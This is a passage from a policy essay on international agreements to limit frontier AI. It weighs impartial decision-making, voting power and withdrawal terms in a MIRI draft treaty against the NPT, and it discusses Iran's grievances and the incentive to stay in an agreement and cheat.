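### What AI researchers say about equal treatment

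Researchers on AI verification have written more about how to check compliance than about who should judge it. Baker's 2023 study lists limiting partiality among the pressures on nuclear negotiators and cites an expert's view that uniform safeguards were a way to avoid discrimination. Baker sees no immediately apparent reason why impartiality would be harder to maintain for AI. That looks optimistic given the power the MIRI draft would give two rivals.

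*Governing dual-use technologies* suggests representing the whole world while reserving permanent seats or extra voting power for the leading AI states. This might persuade those states to join, but it would recreate the kind of hierarchy Iran complains about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly leaves collective decision-making out of its scope, so it doesn't propose a way to prevent a biased vote.

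*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a signatory is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, and that governments will probably want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks may change quickly. The MIRI draft would be much harder to leave than the NPT. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its larger chip clusters, and others may still attack it afterwards if it resumes dangerous work. Iran could leave the NPT on three months' notice, and the treaty would not require it to dismantle any centrifuges.

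Scher and colleagues have a good reason for strict withdrawal terms, since a state might leave to race for superintelligence. But a government that would lose too much by leaving has more reason to stay and cheat. Letting a departing state keep its chips under continued inspection, for uses the agreement permits, would reduce that incentive, though its former partners would have to trust it to keep admitting inspectors.
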